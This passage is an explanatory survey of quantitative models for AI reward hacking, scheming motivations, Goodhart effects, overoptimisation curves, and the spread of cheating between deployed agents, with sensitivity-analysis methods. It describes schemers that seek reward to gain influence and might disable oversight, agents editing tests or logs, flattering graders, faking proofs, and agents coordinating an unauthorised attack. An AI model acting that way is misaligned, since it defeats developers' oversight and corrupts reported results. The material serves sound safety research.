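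One commenter replied that a system with a good understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the first approach. Turner has since conceded that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task.

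A modeller can accept most of Turner's argument and still use the assumption, without believing it, to find flaws in a reward. She asks what behaviour would score highest. If deleting the tests would, the reward has a flaw, even if no system ever discovers it. But she can't learn this way how likely a system is to find each flaw, which she needs to know to decide which to repair first.

Assuming the system gets as much reward as it can also makes it easy to miss reward errors that leave the maximum unchanged. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes one such error in policy gradient training. Suppose a system's responses earn 0.1 on average at first, the best response earns 1, and a bad response mistakenly earns 0.6. The best response still scores highest, so looking only for the maximum won't reveal the error. But the bad response scores above the initial average, so training makes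 it more common, and the system can get stuck near it for a long time.

### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025, extends this kind of reasoning from behaviour to motives. It describes an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its behaviour. A motivation to get X is a pattern that favours actions the system expects to lead to X. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others according to the behaviour they produce.

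The post draws the process as a causal graph. For a coding system, the main path is roughly

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

Influence in deployment is how much a pattern shapes the finished system's behaviour when people use it. The arrow from reward to this influence represents training.

A motivation's fitness is how much its actions during training increase its own influence in deployment. To find it, the modeller works out which actions the motivation would produce and follows the graph's arrows from those actions. She can often take a shortcut by finding the motivation's goal on the graph. For example, a system might aim for a high number in the log file where developers record rewards. The log has no effect on training, but passing tests raises both the logged number and the real reward, so this motivation is fit.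 Fitness also depends on what the system can do. If the system learns to edit the log directly, it can reach its goal without earning any reward, and the motivation is no longer fit.

Under this graph, very different motivations can be maximally fit. A reward-seeker aims at reward, which is the only route to influence. A schemer aims at something it needs influence to achieve, such as long-term power, so it also seeks reward. A mixture of narrow drives can be equally fit if each one takes over when it would increase reward. For instance, one drive might be to hard-code answers when a test is faulty, and another to flatter the grader when one is reading.

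The motivation that developers intended usually earns less reward. Suppose one test in ten is wrong. A system motivated only to write correct programs fails that test and scores 0.9, while systems with other motivations give the wrong answer needed to pass and score 1. If training found the maximum reward, even this small gap would rule out the intended motivation.

The post doesn't go that far. It expects training to stop well short of the maximum, partly because systems may never try some of the exploits that would pay. It compares the process loosely to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both prior beliefs and new evidence:

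final likelihood of a motivation ∝ starting tendency × effect of selection

The starting tendency includes what the system learned from text before reinforcement learning, and any bias in training towards simple or fast computations. If it favours an intended motivation strongly enough, that motivation could persist even if it earns slightly less reward than the alternatives.

### Which levers the graph identifies

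Developers can make the intended motivation fitter by repairing the tests so that correct programs score highest, or by changing the instructions to match what the tests reward, as in inoculation prompting. They can also reward good steps instead of good results. Rewarding steps weakens the link between results and reward, and so weakens any drive towards those results, but it doesn't help against schemers, because they would take whatever steps earned reward.

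Developers can also add an arrow to the graph by keeping some checks out of training and refusing to deploy a system that fails them. Reward is then no longer the only thing that determines influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses one such check, the honest test, in which developers actually give a system control over its own reward inside a sealed environment. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should take it. An influence-seeker, which aims to remain part of the deployed system, should refuse, because developers would probably retrain a system that accepted.

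If developers keep discarding the systems that fail, they may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice. This resembles the earlier example in which a penalty on visible cheating left mostly hidden cheating. A modeller can predict this side effect from the graph, provided they included influence-seeking among the motivations.

### Why it cannot choose between equally fit motivations

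As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, all the maximally fit motivations produce the same behaviour in training. They could behave very differently in deployment, where a schemer might disable the systems that oversee it while a bundle of narrow drives carried on much as before. Selection acts only on behaviour in training, so its effect cancels in the formula above when two motivations are equally fit, and the ratio between them is the ratio of their starting tendencies.

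To choose between these motivations, a developer would have to change those tendencies, which the graph doesn't quantify. Arguments conflict about which motivation is most likely, and nobody knows how much weight each argument deserves. Schemers might be likely because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. But a reward-seeker doesn't have to reason that reward will serve some further goal, and training might gradually remove a reasoning step that makes no difference. Narrow drives need even less reasoning, though they leave a system poorly prepared for an unfamiliar environment.

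Even the phrase "as much reward as it can" is ambiguous. Redwood Research distinguishes a system that pursues the reward for a whole rollout from one that cares only about what reinforces its current action. For the action at step t, that quantity is the return

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, both systems behave identically in training. Yet the second might be safer, because a takeover would need many actions and each one would be pursuing only its own return.

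The graph also stops at deployment. The follow-up post says that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on an AI system's motivations, and the ways systems might influence one another. A commenter on the original post asked what happens if systems keep learning after release. Selection would then continue, and a modeller would have to specify when during deployment she wanted to predict the motivation.

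### How a proxy and the truth come apart

If the reward measured exactly what the developer wanted, a system that maximised it would be ideal. In practice, the reward is a proxy, and the gap between the two can be put into numbers. The simplest model is

U = V + X

where U is the proxy score of a response, V its true value and X an error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero. The average true value of responses with a score of u is then

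E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the variances are equal, a response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because half of its score is probably luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this equation to show that noise alone need not make optimisation harmful, because the expected true value always rises with the score, though more slowly.

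The model can already be used to rank two ways of getting better responses. Suppose the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. If the true values and the scoring errors have equal variances, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the expected true value of the chosen response by about 54%, while halving the typical size of the errors raises it by about 26%. Taking more samples therefore looks more effective, though it takes a hundred times as much computing.

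This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. As a rough illustration, suppose one response in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points. If true values rarely exceed 3, every response that scores above 50 has the bug, and those responses are no better on average than any others. With a heavy tail, however high the developer sets the bar, a response that clears it most likely does so because of an even rarer and larger error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of responses above the bar falls back to the average for all responses as the bar rises.

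Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign form, in which optimising the proxy keeps helping, from a weak form, in which it becomes useless, and a strong form, in which it does harm. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and gives an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. Maximising the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, so the developer needs to know how her errors relate to the goal as well as how large they get.

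### When a limit on change doesn't help

The usual safeguard is to limit how far training can move a policy from where it began. Developers measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities of response x before and after training. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail badly with heavy tails. Take all the responses that score at least t and raise their combined probability from q to c/t, for some constant c. Since they score at least t, the average score goes up by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

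(c/t) · ln((c/t)/q)

In a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this penalty approaches zero as t increases. A policy can therefore achieve an enormous average score while barely changing, by very rarely giving a response with an extremely large error.

The same paper proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the limit makes the true value grow without bound, as long as that value has no upper limit. How loose the limit should be therefore depends on the tail of the errors, which developers seldom measure. Kwa and colleagues looked at two publicly available reward models, networks trained to predict which responses people prefer, and found that the scores mostly seemed light-tailed. But they doubt that the errors are independent of the true value, and they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

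A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward. Tests that award one point or none have no tail, although cheating can still earn the point. She could also measure distance differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which gives much more weight to steep increases in the probability of rare responses. They prove that limiting this divergence bounds the rise in reward for many heavy-tailed distributions where a KL limit would not. In their experiments, limiting it also kept the proxy closer to a more trusted score.

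For best-of-n, the bound grows roughly as (ln n)^(1/θ), where n is the number of samples and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 doubles ln n, which multiplies the bound by about 1.4 when θ is 2, as for normal errors, and by 4 when θ is 0.5. A score that climbs unexpectedly fast as the developer adds samples might therefore be a warning sign.

### The curves of 2022

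Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system optimises a learned proxy too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated a large reward model's score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and true rewards. The true reward first rose and then fell.

They fitted the true reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the curve was

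R(d) = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast optimisation raises the true reward at first, and b describes how much the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses lower it. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b·exp(a/b − 1).

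The exponential makes the second peak much more sensitive to both constants. The table below shows how the peaks change if a/b starts at 4, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Change | Best-of-n: distance to peak | Best-of-n: height of peak | Reinforcement learning: distance to peak | Reinforcement learning: height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a by 10% | +10% | +21% | +49% | +49% |
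| Cut b by 10% | +11% | +11% | +56% | +40% |
| Halve b | 2 times | 2 times | 55 times | 27 times |

Suppose a developer's estimate of b is 10% too low, and she stops at the peak her formula predicts. She goes 11% past the true peak with best-of-n and loses about 1% of the available gain, while with reinforcement learning she goes 56% past it and loses about 13%. The last row mostly shows how quickly the second formula goes outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

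The ranking of the two constants is more reliable than the forecasts. In the first formula, the height of the peak has an elasticity of 2 for a and −1 for b. In the second, the elasticities are a/b and 1 − a/b, which come to 4 and −3 here. So a ranks above b in both. But developers can't set these constants directly. Gao and colleagues found that using a larger proxy in reinforcement learning lowered b but barely changed a, the higher-ranked constant.

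Their other experiments directly tested possible interventions. More preference data helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, with no better result at any given KL divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The form of the reinforcement-learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted its results well, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. A developer can't use data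 that fit both formulas equally well to determine how sensitive the peak is.

### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of repeatedly collecting new preferences and training a new proxy. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total true reward is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

The extra rounds therefore add b·d·ln k. According to this formula, going from three rounds to nine should help as much as going from one to three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with repeated rounds, as the formula predicts, but the improvements began to level off after about three rounds, sooner than it predicts. Gao and colleagues had expected the formula to fail at some number of rounds, but didn't know which.

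They had also found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed. The gain from optimisation is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

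Because of the minimum, the most effective change depends on where the developer starts. If pM is 10,000, the logarithm is about 9.9. With K at 5, more data doesn't raise the bound, while doubling K to 10 raises it by about 41%. With K at 20, relaxing the limit further doesn't help. Only more data does, and very slowly, since she would have to roughly square the number of comparisons to get another 41%. An elasticity calculated when K is below the logarithm is therefore misleading when K is above it, and vice versa.

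To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could reach. For the smallest proxy with noise-free preferences, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so that experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The true reward again came from a reward model, and the researchers reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning.

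Marklund and colleagues instead identify the system's capability as the most important thing to control. They compare a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of what people want with a very capable system that maximises an arbitrary reward. The policy is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot that falls over, whereas the capable system could rearrange the world disastrously. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two cases. Under their conditions, improving a fixed reward based on outcomes enough to avoid catastrophe would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

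That ranking depends a good deal on the assumption of exact maximisation. The assumption excludes systems that fall short of the maximum because of their starting tendencies or because training stopped early, so the ranking can't reflect the effects of levers that work in those ways. Gao and colleagues found that size had almost no effect when they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was about the same. But they tried only two sizes, and they thought neither system was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

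## Modelling failures after deployment

Once a system is in use, the harm it does depends on things that models of training leave out, such as how many people use it and how carefully they check its work. Two very small models can cover much of this. One multiplies the quantities that determine how much harm failures cause, and the other describes how a failure spreads from one AI agent to another.

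### Harm as a product

The first model is

H = N × f × m × L

Here H is the expected harm in a year, N the number of uses, f the failure rate, m the share of failures that nobody catches in time, and L the average harm from each missed failure. Suppose customers give a coding model a billion tasks a year, and it deletes data they need in one task in a million. Reviewers miss 10% of these failures, and each missed failure costs $10,000. The model then fails 1,000 times a year, reviewers miss 100 of those failures, and the expected harm is $1 million.

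All four factors have an elasticity of 1, since a 10% cut in any of them lowers H by 10%. The developer therefore can't rank them by elasticity and has to estimate how much she can reduce each one. For example, more training might halve the failure rate, backups might reduce the harm per failure by 30%, and a second reviewer might cut the missed share from 10% to 2%. Adding the reviewer would then reduce harm the most, because it would divide H by five.

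To decide what to measure, she should consider how uncertain each factor is, and the failure rate is probably the most uncertain. A system that fails once in a million tasks will pass a test of 10,000 tasks without a failure 99% of the time. But a system that fails in 3 tasks out of 10,000 would also pass 5% of the time, and it would cause $300 million of harm. To rule out rates above one in a million with 95% confidence, she would need to test about three million tasks without a failure.

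Multiplying averages also assumes that reviewers are as likely to miss an expensive failure as a cheap one. Suppose nine failures in ten cost $1,000 each and reviewers catch them all, while the tenth costs $91,000 and they always miss it. The average cost is still $10,000 and reviewers still miss 10% of failures, but the expected harm is $9.1 million instead of $1 million.

When even one failure would be a disaster, the developer cares about the probability of at least one uncaught failure, which is roughly 1 − exp(−Nfm). With 100 expected uncaught failures, this probability is practically 100%, and halving any factor leaves it practically unchanged. Even if she cuts the expected number a hundredfold, the probability is still 63%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on measuring such failures, similarly notes that large-scale use can turn unlikely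 events into "eventual certainties".

### Why the choice of units matters

Suppose the developer describes her reviewers by the share of failures they catch, d = 1 − m. Nothing about the system has changed, but the elasticity of harm with respect to d is

(d/H) · (∂H/∂d) = −d/(1 − d)

This elasticity is −9 when reviewers catch 90% of failures and −99 when they catch 99%. A list of elasticities would then make detection seem 9 or 99 times as important as the failure rate.

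The units exaggerate the difference, as they do with Macdonald's elasticity for mosquito survival, because a one per cent change in d can require a very large change in the reviewers' work. Raising d by one per cent from 99% takes it to 99.99%, so reviewers would have to catch 99 of every 100 failures they now miss.

The developer could also restate the failure rate as a success rate of 99.9999%, which would have an elasticity of about −1,000,000, far larger in magnitude than that of detection. She can avoid this dependence on units by calculating how much each available intervention would change H. For example, a second reviewer who reduces the missed share from 10% to 2% divides the harm by five in either set of units.

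### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer can get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few tries, but when the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns.

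Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern,

ln(1/n) ≈ aψₙ + b

where ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to much larger n.

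So −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The invented example below compares two versions of a system, with a factor of 0.5 for version A and 0.7 for version B.

| Number of queries | Riskiest query, version A | Riskiest query, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.000001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1% | 0.35% |
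| 100,000 (forecast) | 10% | 1.9% |

Version A looks safer in the test but is more dangerous at scale, so a developer who compared two safety measures by their worst result in a small test could choose the wrong one.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimating the risk is the worse mistake for safety, and the new method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

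Another test was whether the forecasts could pick the better of two options. With a fixed amount of compute, a tester could generate attacks with a language model that uses a lot of compute per attack, or many more attacks with one that uses less. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the one that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The method can therefore identify large differences between options but is unreliable for small ones.

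The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to a system and that users may find new uses for it. With only ten scores, luck can also affect the line, and the test may not reach far enough into the tail for the straight-line pattern to hold. The forecasts went at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas a widely used system may receive billions of queries a day.

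Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) try to sample rare failures more efficiently. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, they repeatedly shift their sampling towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. This helps them estimate the failure rate, but they still need realistic queries.

### Spread between agents

The product model counts each failure separately, which makes little sense if one failure causes others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

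Wu and colleagues model such events as epidemics. The central quantity is the reproduction number, the average number of other agents that one misbehaving agent leads to misbehave:

R = c × q × T

Here c is the number of contacts per hour, q is the chance that a contact passes the behaviour on, and T is the number of hours the agent keeps exposing others. If R is below 1, each chain of copying eventually dies out, and the first case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. If R is above 1, a single case can set off an outbreak that reaches a large part of the population.

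The three factors have the same elasticity, so this model can't rank them either. But it shows that all three matter far more when R is close to 1.

| R | Average cases per first case | After a 10% cut in contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |

The elasticity of the average number of cases with respect to R is R/(1 − R). The formula resembles the one for the detection rate, but here the large values reflect a real effect, because preventing one copy also prevents all later copies made from it. The number of first cases has an elasticity of 1. If R is above 0.5, a developer should therefore prefer a 10% cut in contacts to a 10% cut in first cases, and the reverse if R is below 0.5.

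Well above the threshold, small changes in R again have little effect. If each agent can catch the behaviour only once, a large outbreak reaches a share z of the population, where z = 1 − exp(−Rz). Cutting R by 10%, from 3 to 2.7, lowers that share only from 94% to 92%. The same percentage cut from 1.1 takes R to 0.99, which is below the threshold, and so prevents large outbreaks.

The number of contacts can also grow without anyone intending it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) considers a forum where every agent reads every post. Making agents ten times less likely to copy a bad post gains nothing if the forum also becomes ten times larger. Agents may also have contacts that their developers don't know about. Wu and colleagues examined public systems for testing agents and found that one widely used setup let supposedly separate runs exchange data over a shared network.

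### What Vaid's experiments measure

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents later worked in teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves.

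Vaid's experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents is the closest match to the spread model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

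Vaid chose the number of contacts and made each submission visible for only one round, so the experiment doesn't measure c or T. It provides evidence about q, but not enough to calculate R. If every exposed agent had exactly one cheating neighbour, q would be about 44%, and six contacts would give an R of about 2.6. If exposed agents typically had three cheating neighbours, q would be about 18% and R about 1.1. A modest intervention might stop the spread in the second case but wouldn't in the first.

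The model also doesn't explain how the cheating began. In the first round, 11% of the agents that Vaid hadn't planted cheated, or about 21 in each network. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these agents must have started cheating without copying it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. On the second network problem, nobody cheated, so one value of q can't describe every task.

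The other experiments show which changes affect q. With one cheat among six unlabelled submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. With six contacts per agent, those rates would give R values of 4.6, 0.9 and 0.15, so a single warning would be just enough to stop the spread. In the networks, warnings reduced cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12% but didn't end it, perhaps because agents kept starting to cheat independently.

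Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents still copied it. Rejecting cheats didn't stop the spread either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated, which with six contacts still gives an R of about 2. Removing rejected work from the record might do more, since agents would no longer see it, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

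Some evidence also suggests that starting new conversations more often might shorten the duration, T. When agents continued in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that agents persuade one another to pass on, also found large differences between models. In its experiments, a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune to these ideas.

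Estimating q from real incidents is harder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the OpenAI agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, an estimate based on their behaviour after reading it would overstate the board's effect on an ordinary agent.

### A test of the threshold

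Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, did estimate a reproduction number. They arranged agents in a chain, and each agent saw k programs that the previous one had written and that had passed the tests. When cheats are rare, their share grows at each step by a factor of

R = kθ/u

where θ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k programs, and u is the chance that it passes without cheating after seeing none. The simpler formula has nothing like u. A more capable agent produces more honest programs that pass, and these dilute the cheats.

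For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimate was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheating programs contained comments justifying the cheat, and below 1 when they did not. Cheating spread along these chains as the justifications became common, and died out in the settings where all the estimates were below 1.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether mixing in honest programs that worked would reduce cheating. They calculated that R would fall to 1 when these made up about 53% of the candidate programs. In the experiment, cheating grew with no added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. The chains were short and artificial, with only three runs in each condition, but the model predicted roughly what share of honest programs was needed.

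The same mathematics applies to a reviewer who decides which programs to pass on. The reviewer multiplies R by the acceptance rate for cheats divided by the acceptance rate for other passing programs. If R is 3.4, the reviewer has to accept cheats less than 29% as often as other passing programs to bring R below 1. A reviewer who rejects half of the cheats and half of the other programs leaves R unchanged.

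### When people react

Neither basic model accounts for changes in people's behaviour. If halving the failure rate led customers to give the coding model 40% more work, harm would fall by only 30%. If reviewers also relaxed and missed twice the share of failures, harm would rise by 40%. Elasticities of 1 apply when one factor changes and the others stay fixed, but users have no reason to keep the others fixed.

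Developers react too, and this can change the ranking completely. Suppose all the failures come from one fault, and the developer repairs it as soon as someone catches a failure. The expected number of missed failures before the first catch is (1 − d)/d, or about 0.11 when d is 90%. This number doesn't depend on the number of uses or the failure rate, provided there are enough uses for someone to catch a failure eventually. If the repair takes a month, about 8 more failures go uncaught, compared with 100 a year if the developer never repairs the fault. Almost all the remaining harm then depends on the speed of the repair, which the product model doesn't include.

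When a failure spreads between agents, there can be little time for this. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents at Google DeepMind that were trying to prove theorems. One found a way to redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. According to Vaid, agents in a DeepMind study of cheating in research swarms reported a cheat to the others but could not stop it from spreading. Letting such agents withdraw a proof from the library would reduce T, while a warning alone can reduce only q.

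## Working out which parameters drive the outcome

The deployment models each have only three or four parameters, which a modeller can rank with a little algebra. With a dozen parameters, or equations that only a computer can solve, she needs a more systematic procedure. She chooses an outcome, lists the parameters, sets a plausible range for each, picks a method, and reports the ranking with its uncertainty. The ranges need the most care, because changing them alone can reverse the ranking.

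### Outcome, parameters and ranges

The outcome should be the quantity the developer will base her decision on. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses a simple model of a river and a dyke in which this choice matters. If the outcome is how far the river rises above the dyke, the dyke's height is the second most influential of five uncertain quantities. If the outcome is the total cost of flooding, maintenance and construction, the dyke's height drops to fourth.

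The list of parameters should include those the developer can't change, because they may determine which intervention works best, as the number of training stages did in an earlier example.

The coding story gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of cheating grow at a constant rate equal to the reward gap, so their final value is

Y = a + b·c

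where a is the starting log-odds, b the amount of training in the model's units, and c the reward gap. Suppose the developer's best estimates are −7, 50 and 0.1. Cheating then starts at about 0.09% of rollouts and ends with log-odds of −2, a share of about 12%.

She isn't sure of any of these numbers. Suppose her errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 for a, 10 for b and 0.05 for c. Each standard deviation measures how far the true value typically lies from her estimate. She should have a reason for each figure. For a, a standard deviation of 1 would be about right if she had found one cheating rollout in 1,000, and about 0.3 would be right if she had found nine in 10,000. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) warns that modellers may be tempted to adjust their ranges, because honest ones can produce an inconveniently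 wide spread of outcomes. Writing down the ranges before calculating the ranking makes this harder.

### Derivatives and elasticities

The method that takes the least computation uses partial derivatives. A partial derivative is the change in the outcome per unit change in one parameter while the others stay fixed. In the example, it is 1 for a, 0.1 for b and 50 for c. These numbers aren't comparable, because one unit of reward gap is the whole difference between always passing and always failing, while one unit of training is a fiftieth of the run.

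Elasticities avoid this problem by comparing percentage changes. Percentage changes in log-odds mean little, so the final odds of cheating, exp(a + b·c), are a better outcome to use. The elasticity is 1 for the starting odds and 5 (the value of b·c) for both the amount of training and the reward gap. A 1% rise in either of those two raises the final odds by about 5%.

But elasticities don't reflect how uncertain each parameter is, and the developer knows the amount of training to within about 20% but the reward gap only to within about 50%. She can include this uncertainty by multiplying each partial derivative of Y by the parameter's standard deviation. The results are 1 for a, 1 for b and 2.5 for c, so the reward gap alone now ranks first.

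If the model is linear, this is all she needs. If it isn't, the derivatives may differ elsewhere in the range. For example, if her best estimate of the reward gap had been zero, the derivative for the amount of training would also have been zero. Training would then have seemed irrelevant, even though it would matter a good deal if the true gap were 0.1.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Many modellers instead set each parameter to the top and then the bottom of its range while keeping the others at their central values. This covers the whole range of each parameter, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

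Suppose a coding model can cheat either by editing the test files or by copying the finished fix from the project's history, and uses whichever method is available. Protecting the test files alone wouldn't reduce the cheating, and neither would removing the history alone, but doing both would stop it. An analysis that changed one factor at a time would therefore rank both at the bottom. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same risk in operations research, where changing two factors together may alter the best solution even if changing either one alone doesn't.

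Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni's 2010 paper *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric argument against varying one parameter at a time. If every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube. A modeller who starts at the centre and varies each parameter while holding the others at their central values can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All her points lie within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. With three parameters, this sphere takes up about half of the cube's volume. With ten, it takes up only 0.25%, and her points cover only ten lines within it.

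The volume measures how much she has left unexplored, though, not how wrong her ranking is. If the parameters don't interact, changing one at a time can rank them correctly however many there are. Even in the example, where b and c do interact, the error is small. Raising b by one standard deviation adds 1 to the final log-odds and raising c adds 2.5, while raising both adds 4 instead of 3.5.

But modellers seldom know beforehand that the interactions are small. Saltelli and Aleksankina's group reviewed 280 highly cited papers from many fields. About a third of the papers changed one factor at a time, but fewer than one in ten used a clearly linear model.

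### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed an improvement that takes little computation in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). The modeller starts from a random point instead of the centre. She changes one parameter by a fixed step and divides the change in the outcome by the size of the step to get the parameter's elementary effect. She then changes the next parameter from this new point, and continues until each has changed once. She repeats the process from several other random points.

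For each parameter, she calculates the average size of the elementary effects, ignoring their signs so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. She also calculates how much the effects vary from one starting point to another. A large average means the parameter is influential, and a large variation means its effect is curved or depends on other parameters.

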